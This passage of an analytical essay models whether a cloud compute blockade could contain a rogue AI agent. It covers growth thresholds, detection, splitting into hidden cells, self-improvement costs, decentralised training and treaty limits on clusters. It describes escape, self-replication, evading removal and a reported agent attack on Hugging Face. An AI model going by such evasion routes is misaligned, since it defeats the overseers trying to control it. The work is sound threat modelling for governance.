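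When agents collaborate, the whole population makes one joint attempt, whose chance of success rises with its size, N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a group of N₀ agents, and β describes how much extra agents help. A population above a critical size grows, while a smaller one shrinks because it succeeds too rarely to replace its losses. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and find it in animals that survive better in groups.

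In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by only about 2.4%, so the first doubling lowers it from 90% to 88%. The critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents and saw them fail to sustain themselves might wrongly conclude that a larger population would also fail.

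If something like this is true, a blockade could stop a population by holding it below the critical size. The 20 nodes in the worked example would hold about 220 agents if they had H200s, fewer than the 463 needed to grow. The same computing power in B200s would hold 1,600, more than enough. The critical size is also extremely sensitive to the assumptions. If a success added half as many agents, perhaps because the blockade made machines scarce, the required success rate would double to 40% and the critical size would jump from 463 to about 1.7 million. If instead β were twice as large, the critical size would be only about 86.

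Nobody has measured these numbers for the task of acquiring hardware. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success on software tasks rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024, but OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for experiments and do not claim that existing populations are near a critical size. The model also omits scarcity, so a population that passes the threshold grows without limit unless scarcity is added.

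### Size and detection

A constant removal rate is another simplification that may favour the agents. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, the sceptical commenter argued that the more labour rogue agents had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. A large population rents more machines, moves more money and harms more people, any of whom might complain. Crawley and Tanaka also hold the loss rate constant, but they mention rising detection as a natural extension.

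Suppose the removal rate in the growth model starts at 2% a day and rises by 1.6 percentage points for every 100 nodes. With a ceiling of 625 nodes, the population settles at 250 instead of 500. Without a blockade, when all 62,500 nodes of the smaller pool are open, it settles at about 495. Detection alone would therefore hold the population to less than 1% of the available supply, and adding a 99% blockade would only roughly halve it.

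Wijk replied that a rogue AI could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Each would have enough labour to work out its own security and operations, so that a mistake in one wouldn't expose the rest. Wijk pointed out that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely, even for well-resourced opponents.

In the model, if the population splits into ten equal cells and each cell's removal rate depends only on its own size, the total rises from 250 to about 455 nodes under the 99% blockade, and from 495 to about 4,500 without it. So if those pursuing one cell cannot find the others, the blockade becomes much more important, because detection alone no longer keeps the population small.

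However, human networks are an imperfect precedent because their members differ, whereas the cells of a rogue AI would probably run the same model and might make the same choices about software, payment and cover stories. A provider that learned to recognise one cell could tell other providers what to look for. The cells could differ on purpose, as Wijk's argument requires, but this would take effort and mean giving up methods that work. Some signs of a large population, such as its total power draw, would also remain however it was divided. At the efficiency NVIDIA reports, the accelerators alone would draw about 385 megawatts for a million agents on H200s, but only about 16 megawatts on GB300s.

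Isolated cells also lose the benefits of working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a single group of 500 agents succeeds slightly more than 20% of the time and grows. If the agents are split into ten isolated groups of 50, they succeed about 13.5% of the time and all ten groups shrink. The cells could keep sharing discoveries, but an investigator could use any message between them to trace one cell to the next.

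The size of the model also limits the number of cells, since each cell needs at least one complete copy. A model that fits on one accelerator could form thousands of cells on the 5,000 H100s left by a 99% blockade. The ten-trillion-parameter model in Wijk's estimate needs 20 nodes, or 160 accelerators, for a single copy, so it could form at most 31 cells. Each cell would have to rent its 160 accelerators in the same data centre without attracting attention.

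## What self-improvement needs

A rogue agent that runs more copies of itself gets more work done, but each copy is only as capable as the first. To become more capable, the agent has to change its model or the software around it. Some of these changes take a few hours on one accelerator, while others take months on tens of thousands working together.

### From better prompts to a new model

The self-improvement method that needs the least computing power leaves the model's weights unchanged. The agent writes better instructions for itself, or better tools, such as programs that organise its notes or check its work. This takes only inference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a model writes about 500,000 tokens to do one day of a human researcher's work, give or take a factor of ten. At 30 tokens a second, an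 agent would write 500,000 tokens in under five hours. On H200s, which each support about 1.4 such agents, renting the hardware would cost about $8.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100, or about $25 of rent, to fine-tune small models for particular tests. The best agent scored 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Agents did better on some narrow targets, and one agent's version of a 4-billion-parameter model beat the developer's version at using software tools.

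Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, takes around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $1,300. Generating the text would probably cost more, about $67,000 for a week on 160 H200s at the same 30 tokens a second per agent.

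An agent that distils its own outputs mostly gets a smaller model, not a better one. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. To gain ability this way, the agent needs a stronger teacher, and the strongest models belong to companies that can close its account, though they may not do so quickly. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

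Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. The computing power required is hard to predict, because it depends on how many attempts the tasks take. Most of the computation is inference, which uses an accelerator's arithmetic capacity inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning runs at 1% to 20% of an accelerator's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

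The last method is to train a new model from scratch. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small example, a model with 72 billion parameters that was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on another 14.8 billion.

One formula relates the hardware and time for any method that changes the weights:

training operations = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

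Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, half its 8-bit rate. A run needs about six operations per active parameter for each token. The table uses these rules with 40% utilisation, except for reinforcement learning, and the usual rent of $2.50 an hour.

| Method | Example | Accelerator-hours | Rent | Time on 160 H100s |
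|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools and prompts | One researcher-day of inference | 3 | $8 | 5 hours, using only one |
| Fine-tuning, small | *PostTrainBench* limit | 10 | $25 | 10 hours, using only one |
| Distillation | 32-billion-parameter model, 4 billion tokens already written | 530 | $1,300 | 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning, large | Covenant-72B, 14.8 billion tokens | 4,400 | $11,000 | 28 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Illustration: as many operations as the row above, at 10% utilisation | 17,800 | $44,000 | 5 days |
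| New model | Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion tokens | 330,000 | $825,000 | 86 days |

The agent in the worked example, with its 160 H100e, could do everything in the table but the last row within a week or two. So a blockade that leaves it even that much computing power can't stop it from tuning itself. The new model in the table is weak by current standards, and training a stronger one would take more computing power than the table shows.

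### How large a run the leftovers allow

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 5,000 H100s yield

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

and 50,000 yield 1.6 × 10²⁶. These are the amounts that a 99% blockade leaves in the smaller and larger pools, if the agent could rent all of it and use it as one cluster. The 40% is slightly generous by Denain and Wu's standards, although they were considering the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

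The next table compares this with well-known models. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, the usual example of a cheap but strong model, comes from its 14.8 trillion training tokens and roughly 37 billion active parameters. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which describes those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Operations | Rent at $2.50 an hour | Time on 5,000 H100s | Time on 50,000 H100s |
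|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.7 million | 19 days | 2 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | 34 days | 3 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $36 million | 4 months | 12 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $115 million | 1 year | 38 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $870 million | 8 years | 10 months |

In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from xAI, as the largest known training run. Larger runs have probably happened since Grok 4 but aren't listed because developers now publish so little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs followed that trend after Grok 4, they reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. A run that size would take 50,000 H100s nearly seven years. Colossus 2, the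 largest known data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and could finish it in about three months.

But the number of training operations only loosely predicts a model's ability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, although training K2.5 took only about 1% as many operations. K2.5's developers could draw on six more months of research. GPT-5 also beats Grok 4, with about an eighth of the compute. So an agent with 5,000 H100s in one place could, in theory, train something close to the best open-weight models of early 2026 in about five weeks. To rival the frontier models of late 2026, it would need to find a much more efficient training method.

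### Why scattered accelerators are worth less than their sum

Hardware left over from a blockade would probably be spread across many providers, which would make training much harder. In the simplest arrangement, each node trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data and exchanges adjustments with the others after every batch. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), accelerators in one node exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and nodes in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes, but ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a node.

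Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model like DeepSeek-V3. Over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years. Even at 1 gigabyte a second, the speed Wijk assumed for a data-centre connection, it would take about 40 years.

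Researchers have found ways to avoid most of this delay. A method called DiLoCo lets each node process up to 500 batches before sharing anything, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Other methods send only the largest adjustments, or round adjustments to a few bits.

But the loss of quality grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 nodes. The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 3.5 for 5,000 H100s, which make up 625 nodes. Training on them for 90 days would then be equivalent to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.6 × 10²⁵, or what the agent could do in that time with only 1,400 H100s in a single data centre. That is still more than DeepSeek-V3's training took. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight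 nodes measured, and it assumes that every node can hold the whole model. DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take more than 1,300 gigabytes at 16 bits, twice the memory of a node of H100s, and training needs much more memory than the weights take up.

Splitting the model itself across nodes solves the memory problem but makes each node depend on the others, so failures matter more. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta owned that cluster and could restart from a saved state on spare machines. A rogue agent would also lose nodes when their rentals ended. With 625 nodes on two-day rentals, it would lose one about every five minutes, and each replacement would have to download the current state of the model before it could help.

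### Training over the internet so far

Covenant-72B is the largest model known to have been trained from scratch on such scattered hardware, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the run, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. Each round used contributions from up to 20 participants, and 16.9 on average. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging adjustments, which the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The accelerators were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, even though the connections between participants were no faster than 500 megabits a second down and 110 up.

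The resulting model roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). By the six-operations rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's training total. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have about 360 H100e, more than twice what the agent gets in the worked example.

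In 2026, Pluralis Research's Agora system trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs. Agora divided the model into seven stages, so no participant needed to hold all of it. It achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. Nodes left 607 times during the run, or about 15 times a day, without stopping it. This is good evidence that software can absorb departures, but two-day rentals on 625 nodes would cause them at a much higher rate. The run took about a twentieth as many operations as Covenant-72B's training.

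Reinforcement learning may suit scattered hardware better. Many nodes can attempt tasks independently and send back only their attempts, while a smaller group of accelerators updates the weights. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. A rogue agent with many leftover nodes and one modest cluster could divide the work the same way.

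Epoch AI expects training over the internet to keep growing and sees no technical barrier to runs at frontier scale. It found that the largest such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training. At those rates the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough hardware this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, peaked at about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is only slightly more than 5,000 H100s deliver at 40% utilisation. A rogue agent would also have to gather its hardware without attracting attention, while volunteer projects recruit in public.

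It is uncertain whether a rogue AI could keep a large training run hidden. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that low-communication training makes it harder to govern AI through a few large, easily detected clusters. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that if developers split a training run among accounts or providers to avoid regulation, providers could probably detect it by comparing records of hardware use and network traffic. They aim to delay such a run until the frontier has moved on, and they count a delay of three years or more as effectively safe.

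Their argument depends on providers checking customers' identities and sharing reports, and on fewer than ten providers being able to host frontier training. Members of a blockade could do this checking and reporting, but providers outside it probably wouldn't, so a run that used only outside providers might go unnoticed. A run that needed even a few members' machines would be much easier to catch.

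### Experiments cost more than the final run

The training run that produces a released model is usually a small part of what its developer spent on compute. Developers also test ideas on models of various sizes, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods close to 2025.

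If a rogue agent had to spend the same proportion on experiments, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would cost it between $25 million and $59 million instead of $5.7 million. On 5,000 H100s, the project would take three to six months instead of 19 days. The multiples for computing operations are probably lower than these multiples for spending, because experiments tend to use accelerators less efficiently than final runs.

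An agent might be able to skip much of this work. A developer catching up with others can read their papers, study their models and avoid ideas that failed. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. An agent that had taken its developer's training code along with its own weights would start with a better recipe than either company had. It would still have to adapt that recipe to worse hardware, and it couldn't afford many mistakes, because a failed run on 5,000 H100s wastes $300,000 a day.

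The leading developers can do far more large training runs than 5,000 H100s would allow. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that in December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. One such run takes four months on 5,000 H100s.

### Whether compute limits software progress

All these estimates assume today's methods. A rogue agent could try to discover methods that get more out of each accelerator. AI systems already do much of the research at the leading companies, and people disagree about whether a large number of AI systems doing research could make rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips. If they could, denying a rogue agent hardware would do less to keep it from improving.

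Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a combination of labour and compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for having too few experiments, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

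To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute in raw operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

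How much computing power self-improvement needs depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some improvements help only at large scale, so small tests can miss them. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But researchers have long predicted the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

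The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that it spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar on final training runs, although the categories may not match. Using the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

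Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give the fullest recent argument that progress could accelerate anyway. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E grows in step with A. Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

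Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

This equation leaves out compute and data, the main things in dispute. For two of the three estimates, the plausible range also extends below 1, where progress would slow down. And the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer economic model, but it doesn't resolve the dispute either, because it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers,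 not the compute they need for experiments and training.

Whether labour can replace experiments matters a great deal for a rogue agent. In the worked example, 160 H200s run about 220 agents at 30 tokens a second, or 570 million tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that equals more than 1,100 researchers, if the model is as good as a human expert and none of the agents has to earn money for rent. The leading companies employ thousands. If labour can replace experiments, this agent could improve its software at something like the pace of a human-run AI laboratory. If it can't, the agent's researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and the accelerators running them would be unavailable for testing ideas.

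The agent might avoid part of this limit by working on small models. Even if experiments must match the size of the model being improved, those for a 27-billion-parameter model fit on a few nodes. Improving a model of that size would help the agent get more out of its own hardware, but the methods it found might not work on models big enough to compete at the frontier.

Neither view suggests that the agent would overtake the leading companies while they keep working. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, some 17,500 times as many as the agent. OpenAI could therefore have far more labour than the agent, and it also runs far more experiments.

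### Waiting for better open-weight models

A rogue agent may not need to do any of this, because it can wait for other people to train better models and release the weights. Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $10 million to train at the assumed rent, not counting experiments, but anyone could download it for free. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* took the same shortcut, downloading a model that its developer had already tuned instead of training their own.

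Waiting also costs little. Four months is the average lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, and one node of H100s costs about $58,000 for that long. The agent has to avoid removal in the meantime, but it needs only a small population to do so. This objection seems right, though limited in scope. A blockade can't keep a rogue agent from improving at the pace of open-weight models, and it would be a mistake to assume the agent will stay as weak as it was when it escaped.

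But an agent that relies on downloading open models stays behind the closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong in 2026, finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer lag is probably more accurate, because developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. The gap has also grown since January 2025. Defenders can download the same models as soon as the agent can, and many defenders can also use the closed ones, so waiting doesn't put the agent ahead of them.

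The supply of free models also depends on companies that can change their release policies. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and Meta has wavered over whether to open its next models, while Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success. If the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing weights, the agent would have to improve the last available model itself, and the cost of training would matter again.

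Until then, its best option is probably to combine the two by downloading a strong model and fine-tuning it for what it most needs, such as earning money or avoiding removal. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves the most compute when the goal is a narrow set of abilities, and the table of costs suggests that a few nodes would be enough. The agent would still lag behind frontier models in general ability, but it might be better at those few tasks than its overall scores suggest.

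An agent that switches to a downloaded model also replaces itself with a model that another developer trained. The new model may not share its goals, may refuse to continue its work or may report it. Fine-tuning could change some of this behaviour, but the agent would have to judge whether it had worked on a model more capable than itself. Human developers can't yet do this reliably, and an agent that cared about its goals might prefer to keep its old weights and improve them slowly.

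## What coverage would be enough

How much of the pool a blockade has to cover depends on what its organisers want to prevent. One node can run a copy of a rogue agent, while training a competitive model takes thousands of accelerators in one place. Rearranging the formula for residual capacity gives the coverage that leaves exactly as much as the agent needs:

required coverage = 1 − need ÷ pool

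Any higher coverage leaves the agent short. The table applies this to five needs, with training at 40% utilisation.

| Need (H100s) | What it makes possible | Pool of 500,000 | Pool of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One copy of a model with several hundred billion parameters | 99.9984% | 99.99984% |
| 160 | One copy of a ten-trillion-parameter model | 99.968% | 99.9968% |
| 2,000 | Training a model like Kimi K2.5 in three months | 99.6% | 99.96% |
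| 10,000 | A run the size of GPT-4's in two months | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | A run the size of Grok 4's in five months, or a million agents on B200s | 80% | 98% |

These figures assume that the agent gets everything the blockade leaves. The training rows leave out experiments and failed runs.

If providers' sizes follow the curve estimated earlier, covering 80% of the pool takes about 21 of 209 signatures, covering 98% takes about 159, and covering 99.6% takes about 199. To deny the agent 8 or 160 H100s, every provider would have to sign, because an average firm in the long tail has about 200 H100e in the smaller pool. In the larger pool it has 2,000, so a single firm that refused could supply a training run like Kimi K2.5's. A one-percentage-point error in measuring coverage of the smaller pool is 5,000 H100e, which is also more than any of the first three needs.

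### When the agent gets only part of the remainder

An agent that can obtain only a share s of the residual needs a larger residual to start with, so the blockade can be looser:

required coverage = 1 − need ÷ (s × pool)

In the worked example the agent got 3.2% of the residual, and under the loose assumptions it got about 19%. The required coverage then becomes:

| Need (H100s) | 500,000 pool, 19% share | 500,000 pool, 3.2% share | 5 million pool, 19% share | 5 million pool, 3.2% share |
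|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.999% | 99.995% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 99% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.9% | 87.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 37.5% | 98.9% | 94% |
| 100,000 | none | none | 89% | 37.5% |

"None" means the agent would fall short even without a blockade. With a share of 3.2%, the organisers can leave 31 times as much capacity uncovered as with a share of 100%, which matters most for the larger needs. To prevent a GPT-4-sized run in the smaller pool, they would need to cover only the four largest clouds, which hold about half of that pool. Money is also an obstacle to such a run, since 10,000 H100s cost $600,000 a day at the assumed price.

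The relaxed figures would not reliably stop a single copy. Coverage of 99.95% leaves 250 H100e in the smaller pool, or about 31 nodes, of which the agent would hold one on average. It would sometimes hold none and sometimes two or three, and one is enough to keep it going. The organisers also don't control s, which could rise from 3.2% towards 19% within months if demand for GPUs fell. Coverage that had been sufficient would then be too low.

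If the agent buys or hijacks eight H100s instead of renting them, none of the coverage figures in the first row is enough, but the figures in the rows for 2,000 and above barely change.

### A threshold that rises every year

A fixed percentage of coverage leaves more computing power outside the blockade as the pool grows. If the smaller pool grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI computing capacity, then 99% coverage leaves 5,000 H100e now, 13,000 after one year and 33,800 after two. To keep the remainder at 5,000, the organisers would have to raise coverage to 99.6% after one year and 99.85% after two.

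Holding the remainder constant in H100e may not be enough, because each H100e becomes more useful over time. Newer chips run more agents for the same arithmetic speed, and training methods improve. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The table shows the coverage needed to hold three different quantities constant.

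| What stays constant outside the blockade | Yearly growth to offset | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (5,000 H100e) | 2.6× | 99% | 99.6% | 99.85% |
| Number of agents it can run | 4.6× | 99% | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| Ability of the best model it can train | 7.8× | 99% | 99.87% | 99.98% |

The second row assumes that providers outside the blockade modernise as fast as everyone else, and the third combines the 2.6-fold and threefold trends.

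All three growth rates could be wrong for the rentable pool. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry. If their share keeps growing, less of the new hardware will be available to other customers, and the pool will grow more slowly than the stock. Growth in new capacity has also slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of further slowing.

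Coverage can also rise without new members joining. If every new chip went to existing members of the blockade, the providers outside it would still have 5,000 H100e after a year, and coverage of the smaller pool would reach 99.6%. MIRI relies on this effect in arguing that a treaty could work without every country joining, because countries outside it couldn't buy new chips and their existing ones would wear out or become obsolete. But this requires control over chip sales, which a rental agreement among cloud companies doesn't provide. Without that control, the organisers have to recruit new providers as fast as they appear.

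If an agent is dangerous only when it can match the frontier, the coverage needed falls over time instead. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the pool. At that rate, the equivalent of a run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 50,000 next year and 250,000 the year after. The coverage needed to prevent such a run in the smaller pool would fall from 98% to 96%, then to 93%. So a blockade might get better at keeping a rogue agent away from the frontier while getting worse at keeping it below any fixed level of ability. The worsening seems more important, because a power grid or a bank doesn't become harder to attack when better AI models exist elsewhere.

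### Limits that others have proposed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction. They suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, though they don't claim that nine would be dangerous. They reason that a limit that is too low hinders a few people's projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone, so it isn't worth trying to find the exact point at which a cluster becomes risky.

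The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100e. Owners of larger clusters would have to put them in facilities open to inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the cost of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The draft also caps an unmonitored cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The treaty's technical body could later lower the 16 H100e limit to eight.

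Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to fit the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would require monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban runs above 10²⁴, which is a bit less than a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty's timetable for finding existing clusters is based on the same reasoning.

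| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach the ban on training | When authorities should have found all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most sizes, inspectors would find a cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run. Clusters of 100,000 are the exception, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are.

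This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that only needs to run. Training takes time in proportion to its size, so inspectors have until it finishes to find it, but a copy is useful as soon as it starts. In the Palisade experiment, a model copied itself through four machines in under three hours. Scher and colleagues say they designed the treaty to prevent training. They write that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

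An agent could do a lot on hardware that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Sixteen H100s can run 16 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model or one copy of a trillion-parameter model. They could also do the larger of the two fine-tuning jobs estimated earlier in about twelve days, without reaching the level that requires monitoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit, because its weights exceed the memory cap. The limit also applies to each cluster separately, so an agent with copies on a hundred small clusters, each with a different owner, might never come near it.

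In an older argument on the discussion site LessWrong, from around the time of GPT-4 Turbo, participants debated how many GPUs it would take to run a dangerous model. One estimated that the AI of the day needed about 128 H100s, while human-level AI might need 1,000 and superhuman AI 2,000 to 100,000. On those estimates, it would be enough to track every cluster large enough to host a dangerous model. If investigators traced an attack to the machines behind it, data centres everywhere could refuse to run that model. Another participant thought the number could be anywhere from about 100 to 100,000 GPUs. Tracking would be fairly easy at 1,000 or more and harder near 100. If ten were enough, someone could hide the server in almost any room in a developed country.

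As of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on 32 H100s, well below both participants' lowest estimates, and the self-copying model in the Palisade experiment needs only one accelerator. If models like these are capable enough to be dangerous, tracking large clusters won't stop them from running. Refusing to run a particular model is also harder when it is open-weight, because thousands of legitimate customers may be using it.

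The forum argument and the draft treaty roughly agree on what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, since nobody has tried such a search. If they are right, authorities could probably detect the larger training runs in the first table, but not a lone copy of the AI. A population of agents is hard to find at any size, because it can spread 2,000 accelerators over 250 separate nodes.

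The 16-H100 limit would also soon be too high unless research stops. If training methods improve threefold each year, the equivalent limit would be about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues cite this as a reason to restrict AI research as well as hardware, since they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

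### What a few copies could do against much larger defenders

If no realistic blockade can stop a few copies from running, the value of a blockade depends on how much harm those copies could do. Defenders would have far more hardware than the agent. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, including 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1 million at Meta's AI lab. The total is about 38,000 times the 160 H100e in the worked example. If the developers set aside 1% of it for defence, they would still have about 380 times as much as the agent.

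*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* disputes an optimistic view that this ratio would decide the outcome. The post describes that view as a "numbers game": if developers learn to make AI systems reliably share human goals, those systems can fight as hard as any rogue, so the side with more AI systems should win. The post objects that this assumes people control a perfectly aligned AI and that it will never create something that goes rogue.

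Outnumbering the attacker helps defenders less when the attacker needs to succeed only once, even if the defenders' AI is perfectly loyal. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, since defenders have to protect every weak point. Suppose 20 nodes of H200s run 220 agents, each agent attacks ten targets a day, and defenders stop 99.9% of the attacks. The agents would succeed about twice a day. If a blockade cut them to one node with 11 agents, they would succeed about once every nine days.

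This reduces the damage by 95% for harms that add up, such as fraud or ransom payments, but it mostly just delays a harm that needs only one success, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. Better defences would also help in both cases. If defenders stopped 99.99% of attacks instead of 99.9%, a tenth as many would succeed, the same reduction as if the agent lost 90% of its hardware.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that a serious intrusion may need little hardware by a data centre's standards. If its roughly 700 agents had used a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would have fitted on 64 nodes of H200s or four nodes of B200s. The four B200 nodes equal 73 H100e, less than half of what the agent gets in the worked example. The attack probably used more hardware than this, because OpenAI's models may be larger and the main agents reasoned at great length. It was contained quickly, which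 suggests that a group this size can do real damage to one company without threatening everyone.

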